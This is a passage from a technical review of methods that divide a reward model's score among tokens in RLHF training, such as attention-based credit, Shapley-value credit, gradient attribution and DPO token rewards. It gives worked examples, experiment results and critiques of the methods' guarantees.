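| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews the attention weights clearly helped, and ABC matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. The reward there came from a sentiment classifier rather than a preference model. Most of the benefit disappeared when the policy's own attention replaced the reward model's, which suggests that the reward model's attention weights carry useful information. On summaries, the three methods' results were too close to tell apart. On dialogue, splitting the reward evenly gave about 86% of ABC's improvement over ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards earlier and only a little from choosing where to put them. ABC's dialogue responses beat those from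 ordinary training in 69% of comparisons scored by AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated judge, but Chan and colleagues don't report the same comparison with an even split.

The results were similar when Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, up to 140–160 tokens. Ordinary training often became unstable, while ABC and the even split both stayed stable.

ABC did worse in Li and colleagues' tests. In question answering it scored far below ordinary PPO with both LLaMA models, and with LLaMA3-8B it scored marginally below the model before any reinforcement learning. It also scored below PPO on summaries. Li and colleagues suggest that attention fails to capture the reward model's true credit and so misguides the policy. That is plausible, but they were testing a rival to their own method and didn't isolate the cause. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing Chan and colleagues' summarisation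 results and switched to another implementation. ABC's gains seem to depend on the reward model, the task and details of the code.

### ABC's guarantee

Chan and colleagues also offer a proof that ABC is potential-based shaping, and hence that any policy which is best under ABC's rewards is also best under the original score. Their potential at a given point is the final score multiplied by the sum of the shares of all tokens so far. After "Mary Shelley wrote it in", that sum is 0.45, so the potential is 0.9 if the policy goes on to write "1818" and −0.45 if it writes "1918".

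This gives one state two potentials. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states that the shaping theorem requires a potential based solely on the state, which for text is what the policy has written so far. Chan and colleagues' notation partly avoids the problem by assuming that the policy always picks its most likely token, so each prefix has only one continuation. When the policy samples instead, they suggest taking expectations. But the continuation changes as the policy learns, so the potential isn't fixed, and training bases rewards on the sampled response rather than on an expectation.

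*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to loosen the condition. A 2015 method converted arbitrary rewards into potentials that also depended on the action and the time, but a 2022 paper showed that the conversion can change the best policy. The general theory doesn't settle whether ABC's extra reward preserves the best policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) calls an extra reward optimality-preserving if it leaves the best policies unchanged whatever reward it is added to. ABC's extra reward depends on the score it is added to, so it falls outside that definition.

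The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that the shares add up to 1. The token rewards of each complete response then add up to its original score, so every policy has the same expected total as before, and the best policy is the same with or without a drift penalty. Li and colleagues use this principle, known as return equivalence, as one of their two justifications for RED. It holds for ABC when the shares replace the reward at the end or when a developer mixes the two in proportions that add up to 1. Chan and colleagues state their proof for a version that adds the shares to the original reward, so a score of 2 becomes a total of 4. Doubling every score doesn't change the best policy unless there is a drift penalty, in which case it has the same effect as halving β.

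So the sum is enough to preserve the best policy, but not to ensure that ordinary training finds it. The usual advantage estimate, which Zhang sets out, counts only the rewards from the current token onwards. With RED this is harmless, because the rewards for "Mary Shelley" are fixed before the policy chooses a year. With ABC, the choice of year changes those earlier rewards from +0.60 to −0.30, and the estimate for the year omits that change.

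In the table above, the year and end marker together receive 55% of the attention. The rewards still to come are 1.1 after choosing "1818" and −0.55 after choosing "1918", and their average at the 70/30 split is about 0.6. The estimated advantage of "1818" is therefore about 0.5 instead of 0.9, which is too small but has the right sign.

A different division of attention can reverse the sign. Adding 3 to both scores makes them 5 and 2. If the reward model puts 30% of its attention on the year and end marker in the right answer but 90% in the wrong one, perhaps because the error stands out, the rewards still to come are 1.5 for the right year and 1.8 for the wrong one. Training then pushes the policy towards "1918", even though the totals favour "1818". A perfect critic wouldn't help, because it would predict the same misleading quantity. Weighting each token by the total for the whole response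 would remove the error, but then the division of the score would have no effect on training.

### Reward models trained on partial responses

RED avoids this problem but depends on prefix scores that the reward model never learned to produce. In a small check by Rashid and colleagues, such scores matched people's choices between partial summaries only about half the time. Their remedy is to train the reward model on partial responses too. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length i and let the shortened pair inherit the original label:

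loss at length i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

In the *Frankenstein* pair, the first five tokens are the same in both answers, so the difference in scores there is 0 whatever the reward model does, and the pair provides no training signal about those tokens. The answers diverge at the sixth token, where the loss is lower if the opening with "1818" scores higher. The loss therefore penalises the end-marker-only attribution, which gives both openings the same score at that point, and the reversed attribution, which gives the wrong year a higher score.

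An inherited label can be wrong for a particular opening, since a rejected response may begin better than the preferred one. Rashid and colleagues therefore prove what the scores estimate over many pairs. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model,

σ(r(opening A) − r(opening B)) = the probability that a response beginning with A is preferred to one beginning with B

The probability refers to the responses in the dataset. If their writers usually got the date wrong, "Mary Shelley wrote it in" would score lower than "Mary Shelley wrote it" followed by a full stop. The penalty for "in" would correctly reflect that those writers were likely to make a mistake next, even though the word itself is not an error and the policy being trained might know the date. These scores are like a critic's values in reinforcement learning, except that they describe whoever wrote the data instead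 of the current policy.

Even with unlimited data, the equation is only approximate in general, because a single prefix score per opening can't represent every pattern of wins. Suppose opening A always leads to responses that score 0, and opening B leads equally often to +3 and −3. Each beats the other half the time, so they must receive the same prefix score. But against a third opening that always leads to a score of 2, A wins about 12% of the time and B about 37%, so they would need different scores.

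Using these scores in RED raises another problem. The loss compares prefixes of the same length, so adding a constant to every score at that length doesn't change the loss, but it would move RED's reward between neighbouring tokens. Rashid and colleagues pad the shorter response once it has ended, and only those padded comparisons can constrain how scores at different lengths relate to each other.

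Their experiments used the scores for steering, where such constants are harmless. The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model over 100 samples, with standard errors. The methods in the first and middle columns always take the top-scoring token, while the method in the last column samples tokens.

| Task and language model | Trained on complete responses | Trained on partial responses, top token | Trained on partial responses, sampled |
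|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT2-large | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.06 ± 0.20 | 2.36 ± 0.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7b | −0.97 ± 0.19 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
| General instructions, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |

On summaries, partial training with sampling came close to PPO's 2.41 without changing the language model's weights. The improvement over complete-response training was statistically significant on summaries and, more narrowly, on general instructions (p = 0.04), but not on dialogue (p = 0.46). With the same decoding rule, dialogue showed no improvement. In the translation test, the BLEU score rose from 29.4 to 33.2, though the uncertainties are again large.

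The amount of partial data also mattered. The summary reward was 1.64 with as many partial examples as complete ones, barely above the 1.57 from complete responses alone. It rose to 2.36 with twice as many partial examples and fell to 2.23 with three times as many.

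## Credit from deletion, gradients and learned allocation

Another way to measure what a part of a response contributes is to remove it and score what remains. The result depends on what else the response contains. Removing a wrong date helps a response that is otherwise right but may make no difference to one that also names the wrong author. Cao and colleagues' method, SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards), handles this by averaging over many deletions.

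### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SCAR the players are parts of a response and the payoff is the reward model's score. For any set S of parts, v(S) is the score when only those parts remain. The credit of part i is

credit of i = Σ [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where N is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in score when part i joins S. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The formula therefore imagines adding the parts to a blank response one by one, and averages the effect of part i over every order.

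The wrong *Frankenstein* answer has two parts, A ("Mary Shelley wrote it") and B ("in 1918"). Suppose v(A) = 1.5, v(B) = −0.5, v(AB) = −1, and a blank response scores 0.

| Order of adding | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.5 | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| B, then A | −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The averages add up to −1, the score of the whole answer. Deleting each part once from the full answer would instead give −0.5 for A and −2.5 for B, which add up to −3 and make the correct name look like a mistake.

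The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties: the credits add up to the total, parts with equal effects get equal credit, a part with no effect gets none, and the credits for a sum of two scoring functions are the sums of the separate credits. Cao and colleagues call the division fair because of these properties. But the properties only concern how to divide v, so they can't make v correct. In the example, the raters' choices are direct evidence only about v(AB), because nobody compared responses with parts deleted.

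The value v = 0 for a blank response is also defined, not measured. If the reward model scored everything 3 points higher, as the comparisons allow, A's credit would be 2 and B's would be 0, so the wrong date would no longer be penalized. In general, adding a constant to the scores adds that constant divided by N to each part's credit. This problem is milder than the corresponding one with attention shares, because the gap of 2 between A and B stays the same.

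During training, SCAR gives each part's credit to its last token and nothing to the other tokens. A developer can also keep some of the original reward at the end of the response. The credits add up to the score, so the best policy stays the same. As with attention, though, later text changes the credit of earlier text. Suppose that "in 1818" alone scores 0.3, while the full correct answer scores 2 as before. "Mary Shelley wrote it" then gets 1.6 in the correct answer and 0.5 in the wrong one, while the correct date gets 0.4 and the wrong date gets −1.5. The usual advantage estimate counts only future rewards, so it puts the difference between the two dates at 1.9 instead of 3, though the sign is right, at least in this case.

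### Grouping tokens, and scoring text with holes

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of parts, so N parts require 2^N scores. Twenty parts require over a million, and responses often have hundreds of tokens. Cao and colleagues therefore treat each token as a separate part only in very short responses. For medium-length responses, they use a grammatical parser to group tokens into phrases, and for long ones they use whole sentences.

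Another reason to group tokens is that some are word fragments whose meaning depends on what follows. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) points out that the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 includes fragments such as "cod", "neo" and "redd". Such fragments are harder to reward individually because their contribution depends on the tokens after them. But grouping makes credit less fine-grained. If "in 1918" is one part, SCAR puts −1.5 on its last token and doesn't distinguish between the preposition and the year.

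Even with grouping, SCAR approximates Shapley values by using Owen values, a version for players who belong to groups. To calculate a part's credit, it tries subsets of the part's own group but includes or excludes every other group as a block. With twelve parts in three groups of four, this cuts the comparisons for one part from 2,048 to 32. SCAR also nests groups inside larger groups, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each extra part.

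The more serious difficulty is what replaces the deleted text. Cao and colleagues write that v(S) would ideally be the expected score when the policy rewrites the missing parts, but in practice they fill the gaps with empty spaces. Preference reward models are trained on fluent, complete responses, not fragments like "[blank] in 1918". Suppose the model scores that fragment −2.5 instead of −0.5 only because it is ungrammatical. A's credit rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and B's falls from −1.5 to −2.5, though the score of the actual answer is unchanged.

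*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's co-authors, criticises earlier methods because partial sequences lie outside the reward model's training distribution. It presents SCAR as the remedy because SCAR assigns credit to the components of a full sentence. This doesn't follow, because SCAR ends with a complete response but calculates the credits from partial ones. Those partial responses can also have gaps in the middle of a sentence, which prefixes don't have. The SCAR paper is more careful and lists meaningful scores for partial text as an assumption, which it says may fail for rule-based scorers that check only a final answer.

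### SCAR's experiments

Cao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows the mean reward on test prompts.

| Task and policy | Whole score at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

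Splitting the reward evenly did worse than the ordinary method on instructions, although it had helped in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment with the same kind of policy.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging 1,000 pairs of summaries, SCAR's won 61.2% of the time against those from ordinary training and 60.3% against those from attention-based credit. On instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SCAR won 56.3% and 54.9% of the time, respectively. However, SCAR with single tokens earned less reward per GPU-hour on summaries than attention-based credit, and only the phrase version earned more than the baselines.

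The paper prints one full set of token credits, for a film review calling some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while the words of the complaint all get negative credit. Dividing the review's positive score by attention shares couldn't have given any word negative credit. Within the complaint, "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5, though most readers would blame "disturbing" more. The scorer was a sentiment classifier, so this odd result may come from the classifier, the blanks or the approximation, and the credits alone don't show which.

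### Estimating a replacement from the gradient

Deletion is expensive because every altered response needs its own pass through the reward model. Process-to-token attribution (P2T), the method of *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimates all the replacements at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. In these terms, the influence of token i, measured as before by putting a padding token in its place, is

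Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

E is the list of embeddings for the whole text, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, e₀ is the padding token's embedding, and R is the reward model's score. P2T approximates this by

Iᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e₀)

The gradient ∇ᵢR is how fast the score changes as each number in eᵢ changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the gradients for every token.

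The approximation assumes the score changes in a straight line between the padding token and the real one. Suppose each embedding were a single number, 0 for padding and 2 for "1918", and the slope of the score at "1918" were −0.3. The estimated influence would be −0.6. But if the score had dropped steeply between 0 and 1 and then levelled off, the true influence could still be the −2.2 of the earlier example. A variant of P2T, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two embeddings, which raised accuracy from 52.6% to 53.8% in the paper's tests.

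P2T then converts influences into rewards:

reward of token i = R + ω × R × exp(Iᵢ) / Σ exp(Iⱼ)

The last fraction is a softmax, which turns the influences into positive shares that add up to 1, and ω is a constant, 0.6 by default. Every token receives the full R in addition to its part of the softmax term, so the token rewards don't add up to R, although *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* says they do. For a step of 100 tokens with R = 1, the sum is 100.6. If one token has an influence of 2 and the others 0, it receives about 1.04 and the others about 1.01 each. Unless the influences are very uneven, the formula gives every token nearly the same reward.

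Negative scores cause a worse problem. When R is −1, the token with the most positive influence gets the largest share of the penalty. In the wrong *Frankenstein* answer, the largest share would go to "Shelley" instead of "1918". A scorer that never goes below zero would avoid this, but preference scores are often negative.

P2T's own experiments used process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution, rather than preference scores. The training data covered mathematics, code and problems with images. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

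| Model | Before training | Correct-answer reward | P2T added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.8% | 45.6% | 51.9% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.1% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.0% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 61.7% | 65.7% | 68.5% |

P2T averaged 40.7% on a mix of mathematics and code, compared with 38.4% for SPRO and 36.0% for PRIME, two methods that compute token rewards from log-probabilities.

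Part of the gain over the correct-answer baseline comes from the process reward model, which the baseline didn't use. In an ablation (a rerun with one component changed or removed), accuracy was 48.0% with correct answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added and 53.8% with P2T's token rewards. Dividing the step scores among tokens therefore added about 3 points. But replacing the padding token, which stands in for absent text, with the end-of-text token lowered accuracy to 50.3%, no better than leaving the step scores undivided. As with SCAR's blanks, the credits depend on the choice of stand-in, which mattered as much here as dividing the scores.

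### Comparing two directions

P2T bases a token's credit on what would happen if the token were deleted. But training only makes a token more or less likely, taking probability from the alternatives or giving it to them. Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), published in October 2026, bases credit on that change in probability.

At each position, the policy computes a list of numbers called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. DATC keeps GRPO's shared advantage for the response, A, but weights the positions differently:

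dₜ = gₜ · kₜ

wₜ = T × softmax(A × dₜ / τ)

advantage of token t = A × wₜ

The symbols are:

- kₜ is the direction in logit space that makes the written token more likely. Its entry is 1 minus the token's probability for the written token, and minus the probability for every other candidate.
- gₜ is the direction that raises the reward model's score, divided by the spread of scores in the group of sampled responses.
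- dₜ is positive if making the written token more likely should raise the score.
- T is the number of tokens in the response.
- τ controls how uneven the weights wₜ may be. Their average is always 1.

If A is negative, training pushes the written token down, and A × dₜ is large where pushing it down should help most.

In the running example, the policy writes "1818" with probability 0.7 and "1918" with probability 0.3, and the wrong response has an advantage of −1.73. Suppose the reward model's gradient correctly predicts scores of 2 and −1 for the two years. The entries of g are then about +0.48 for "1818" and −0.48 for "1918", while those of k are −0.7 and +0.7. This gives d ≈ −0.68 and A × d ≈ +1.2. For the words before the year, which the policy was certain to write, k is zero and so is d. With τ = 1 and the end marker's weight fixed at 1, as in the paper, the year gets a weight of about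 2.4 and each earlier token about 0.73. Their advantages are −4.1 and −1.3. (The experiments also rescale d within each response, a step omitted here.)

DATC still gives the correct name a negative value. Its weights are always positive, so it can change how much each part of a response counts, but it can't reward one part and penalise another. This does no harm here, because the policy is already certain of the name and a small penalty barely changes that.

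Calculating gₜ requires a predicted score for every candidate token b:

predicted score with b = R + fₜ · (W_b − eₜ)

Here R is the actual score, fₜ is its gradient at position t, eₜ is the embedding of the written token and W_b is the reward model's embedding of b. DATC uses the same linear approximation as P2T, but with real alternative tokens in place of padding. Its credit estimates a token's influence on the score, taking the policy's probabilities into account. This is not an advantage, because the approximation keeps the rest of the response fixed, including everything after position t.

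The formula also requires the policy and the reward model to have matching tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the policy has a token "1918" but the reward model splits it into "19" and "18", the reward model has no W_b for "1918". DATC needs the reward model's gradient, so it can't use a reward model that returns only scores.

### DATC's experiments and ablations

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* reports training on 2,000 general instructions, with eight sampled responses for each. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. With Qwen3-14B-Base, the win rate was 49.6% for DATC and 37.4% for GRPO. The rates were 12.6% and 9.7% with Llama-3.1-8B-Base, and 27.1% and 21.6% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, they were 73.7% and 72.8%,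 a gap smaller than DATC's standard deviation of 1.6 points across three seeds. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to GPU time.

The most informative results come from Qwen3-14B-Base. All the trained policies below started from the model in the first row. Arena-Hard is a second win rate, measured on difficult user prompts, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for two-turn conversations.

| Training | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
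|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.75 | 7.0% | 3.2% | 6.53 |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7.66 |
| RED (prefix-score differences) | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% | 6.93 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |
| DATC, direction removed | −4.02 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.71 |

P2T had produced large gains in mathematics but made almost no difference here, where the scorer was trained on preferences and the instructions were open-ended. RED did much worse than plain GRPO, although Li and colleagues had found that RED beat PPO. A rival's implementation may understate how well a method works, but neither method's advantage seems to transfer automatically.

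The shuffled version keeps the same set of weights for each response but assigns them to the wrong tokens at random. All four measures then fall slightly below GRPO's, so DATC's gain can't come merely from making the weights uneven. This is a much stronger result than RED's robustness to added noise, and the best evidence among these methods that the location of the credit matters for training. However, DATC places credit where the reward model's gradient indicates that an update will help, and a reader might still place the fault elsewhere.

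Shuffling introduces random errors in the weights and does a little damage. Removing the direction introduces a systematic error and does far more. This version keeps the sizes of g and k but ignores the angle between them, so it always sets the weights as if making the written token more likely would raise the score. In a bad response, it puts the most weight on the positions where the gradients are smallest. The policy ended up worse than before training.

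The paper also varied the cap on a single token's weight. The AlpacaEval score was 41.5% with a cap of 2, 49.6% with 4 and 46.0% with 8.

Seven people compared complete responses from four of these methods on 120 new prompts and voted for the best, without seeing any token weights. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 16.7%, P2T 15% and RED 3.3%. The weights appear only in four excerpts that the paper chose as illustrations. In one, a response about Amazon wildlife lists high precipitation under the heading "Tap water". DATC puts a high penalty on "water", but a reader might say the mistake was "Tap".

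DATC treats the logits at each position as if training could adjust them separately, but all positions share the same network weights. The paper checked this simplification on 100 batches of responses by comparing DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO with the advantage from an actual update. The two had a rank correlation of 0.62, and DATC did better than GRPO in every batch. The effect of the actual update was calculated from the same reward gradient, so the check tests the assumption about separate positions but not the linear approximation of the score.

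### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) argues against assigning credit ever more finely. Raters judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal appropriate, so a sentence is closer to what they evaluate than a token is. If the score is noisy, dividing it more finely can concentrate the noise on a few tokens. The method first divides the score among sentences, then makes a limited adjustment among the tokens in each sentence.

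In the first stage, the method makes up to three versions of each sentence, each with one word deleted. It records how much each deletion changes the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding. A regression then estimates the direction in embedding space that affects the score. Chen and colleagues use a formula from bargaining theory to combine these directions into positive shares that add up to 1.

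Two features of this stage limit what the shares can mean. Three observations can't determine a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the estimated direction depends heavily on the regression's built-in bias toward small coefficients. If the sentences' directions are unrelated to one another, the bargaining formula makes each share proportional to the length of the sentence's direction, so a sentence that strongly lowers the score gets as large a share as one that raises it equally strongly.

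In the second stage, a small network called the allocator reads the policy's hidden state at each token and outputs a positive number. Dividing by the sentence's total gives the token's share, c. The method multiplies this by the sentence's share to get a weight w, and training uses

advantage of token t = A × [ (1 − λ) + λ × clip(wₜ / average w) ]

where A is the advantage of the whole response, λ sets the strength of the adjustment and "clip" keeps the ratio within fixed limits. As in DATC, all tokens in a response normally keep the same sign.

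Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. With a larger reward model as judge, their method beat ordinary PPO in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 39.5%. It narrowly beat SCAR, 45.8% to 44.1%. It beat PPO on all four other datasets, but lost to attention-based credit on two of them and to SCAR on one. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and Qwen3-4B as the policy, it beat PPO 56.8% to 29.8% and SCAR 46.3% to 35.6%. A training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for PPO, mostly because of the word deletions. SCAR took 27.0 seconds.

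The evidence on stability, the paper's main claim, is mixed. In the first 1,000 steps, S2T-RLHF's training objective fluctuated by an average of 0.001 per step, against 0.011 for PPO, but the reported spreads, 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than the averages. In one run with a high learning rate, the rewards of SCAR and attention-based credit fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF's did not. This supports the worry about amplified noise, though a single illustrative run is limited evidence.

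### What fixes the division among tokens?

The formulas require each sentence's token shares to be positive and add up to 1, which "Mary" and "1918" can satisfy in any proportion. Nor does the allocator have labelled tokens to learn from. It learns through the policy's own loss while the policy trains, and Chen and colleagues write that loss as

loss = −(advantage of token t) × log(probability of token t)

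averaged over tokens. Following this loss leads to a strange place. In a good response, each token adds its advantage times −log(probability). That is 0 for "Mary", which the policy was certain to write, and 0.36 times the advantage for "1818", which had a probability of 0.7. The allocator can lower the loss by moving weight from the year to the name, even though the year is what made the response good. In a bad response the incentive reverses and favours improbable tokens. It would pick out "1918", but only because the mistake happened to be the less likely choice.

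In practice, PPO replaces the logarithm with the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Before the first update, that ratio is 1 for every token. Because the weights have a fixed average, the loss is then the same however credit is divided among the tokens, apart from clipping. The division therefore depends on the allocator's initial weights and small differences between later updates.

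The experiments suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a well-trained allocator. Chen and colleagues pretrained an allocator on the same data and reward model, froze it, and compared it with the usual allocator, which starts from random weights. Pretraining didn't make training more stable and sometimes made the rewards slightly more variable. They conclude that stability comes from the bounded structure rather than from what the allocator can learn.

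Some unevenness in credit within a sentence seems to help. Replacing the allocator with an even split inside each sentence lowered the win rate against PPO from 53.3% to 48.5%, while a simpler linear allocator lowered it only to 52.9%. The win rates are based on finished responses, so the two allocators could credit different tokens and still produce nearly the same win rate.

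## Credit from a trained language model's probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without the reward model that all the methods described so far start from. The trained model's probabilities then yield a number for every token, which several later methods use as a token reward.

### From the preference loss to a token reward

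DPO rests on a known result about training with a drift penalty of strength β. The best possible policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score:

best policy's probability of a response = reference probability × e^(score / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. Solving for the score gives

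score = β × log(best policy's probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term with Z cancels. DPO puts the remaining log ratio in place of the score and the model in training in place of the best policy:

loss = −log σ(β × log ratio of preferred response − β × log ratio of rejected response)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum with one term per token. Each term is a token reward:

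token reward = β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives the token and p₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.02. Its reward is 0.1 × log(0.2), or about −0.16. A rise from 0.10 to 0.50 would give +0.16.

This is the drift penalty from earlier with its sign reversed. The policy is penalised for drifting towards a token, so the best policy does it only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty. The size of the drift is therefore a measure of how much the token was worth.

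The formula also limits how much positive reward a token can receive, but not how much negative reward. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.95, the token's reward can be at most 0.1 × log(1/0.95), or about 0.005. In the *Frankenstein* example, "Mary" and "Shelley" receive no reward because both models are certain to write them.

### What the token reward measures

Rafailov and colleagues showed what the token reward equals if training reaches the best policy:

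β × log(p / p₀) = reward for this step + value after the token − value before it

The value here is the expected reward if the best policy writes the rest, minus the drift penalties it will incur. The token reward is therefore the best policy's advantage, not that of the policy at some point in training. It is also potential-based shaping with the value as the potential, so it doesn't matter whether the original score was placed on the end marker or on the year.

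The earlier penalty for the harmless word "in" therefore appears here too. Suppose again that the reference model writes "Mary Shelley wrote it" and then adds a date 80% of the time, and that the 1818, 1918 and undated answers score 2, −1 and 1.6. With β at 1, which keeps the numbers readable, the best policy's token rewards depend on how often the reference model gets the year right:

| Reference model's accuracy on the year | "in" | "1818" | "1918" |
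|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.05 | +0.64 | −2.36 |
| 10% | −0.55 | +1.93 | −1.07 |

In the second row, the preposition gets about half the penalty of the error, and it gets the same penalty in the correct answer. The error also gets a smaller penalty than in the first row because the value had already fallen at "in".

Zero also does not separate good tokens from bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the token reward, averaged over the reference model's own choices, is never positive, and that it is negative wherever the two models differ. In the first row, the average for the year is −0.86. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, which should make even those responses' rewards negative on average. A slightly negative reward is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

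This describes the best policy, but actual training uses only a finite set of pairs, and its loss still depends only on each response's total reward. DPO rules out the reversed attribution from earlier, because a reward of +5 for "1918" would require a probability of 74, and the maximum is 1. But a milder reversal is possible if the model raises "1918" from 50% to 75% and almost never ends the response there, which could produce the required gap of 3 between the two totals. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

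### Inserted errors

The best-known evidence that DPO's token rewards can locate a mistake comes from the same 2024 paper. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They then took a correct summary, changed a few words to make it false, and coloured each token by its reward.

The post was by someone who had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and was offered $38,000. The altered summary gave the offer as 250k and described the entry-level job as a management position. The colours marked both false statements, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error still stood out, so the model had not simply lowered every reward after the first.

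The design is good because the two summaries are otherwise identical, so any change in the colours comes from the edit. But the demonstration used only three edited summaries. The other two contained the false details "busted knee" and "iPhone", and the colours highlighted both. The researchers chose the errors themselves, gave no error rate, called the results qualitative and asked for a larger study.

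A less direct test used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and continues the most probable ones. For a DPO model, this amounts to searching for a high total reward. Five beams raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10–15% on 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so searching for a higher total reward helped only up to a point.

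Later papers show examples where the token rewards look worse. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked for the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are in descending order. DPO gave lower rewards to a few wrong tokens in the rejected answer, such as "13", but the other rewards were nearly uniform. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) includes a single example, in which DPO picked out some of the good tokens, missed others and gave high rewards to some bad ones. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a school mathematics problem where the largest rewards fell on line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, while important amounts of money got little reward.

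Each of these papers proposes a competing method and uses a hand-picked illustration, so the illustrations, like the three edited summaries, are examples rather than measurements. The line breaks have a plausible explanation. A log ratio is large wherever training changed the model's probabilities, so a model that has learned a new layout will have large log ratios at line breaks, whether or not the layout had anything to do with the answer being right.

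### Pairs that differ in a few words

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, DPO-BMC, changes both the data and the loss. They were concerned that the two responses in an ordinary pair come from separate attempts and differ in many ways unrelated to quality. They had GPT-4 rewrite only the undesirable parts of each rejected response, using the preferred response as a guide, and then replaced the preferred response with the corrected version. The resulting pairs resemble the *Frankenstein* pair, where the shared words cancel and the comparison isolates the year.

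The new loss multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight:

- for tokens that the rewrite left alone: 1
- for tokens that differ between the two versions: 1 + the smaller of 1/p and a cap

The best cap was about 3, so a changed token counts between two and four times as much as an unchanged one. Improbable tokens get the most weight because Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage tends to have a low probability, while later ones have high probabilities because they fit what came before. If "1918" were two tokens, "19" and "18", the larger weight would go to "19", where the mistake is.

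With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks was 65.1%, against 61.3% for DPO, and accuracy on mathematics was 49.6%, against 48.3%. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.0% to 22.4%. The rewritten pairs contributed more to these gains than the weights did. Used alone, the pairs reached 63.4%, 49.1% and 20.6% on the three measures, and the weights reached 62.5%, 48.8% and 17.7%.

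In the number-sorting example, DPO-BMC gave high rewards to "descending order" and penalised the wrong tokens more clearly than DPO did. On held-out pairs, DPO-BMC gave the preferred response the higher total reward 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for DPO. Two models can therefore rank responses almost equally well and still divide the credit very differently. The weights also rest on the assumption that GPT-4 changed the right words.

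### DPO rewards in reinforcement learning

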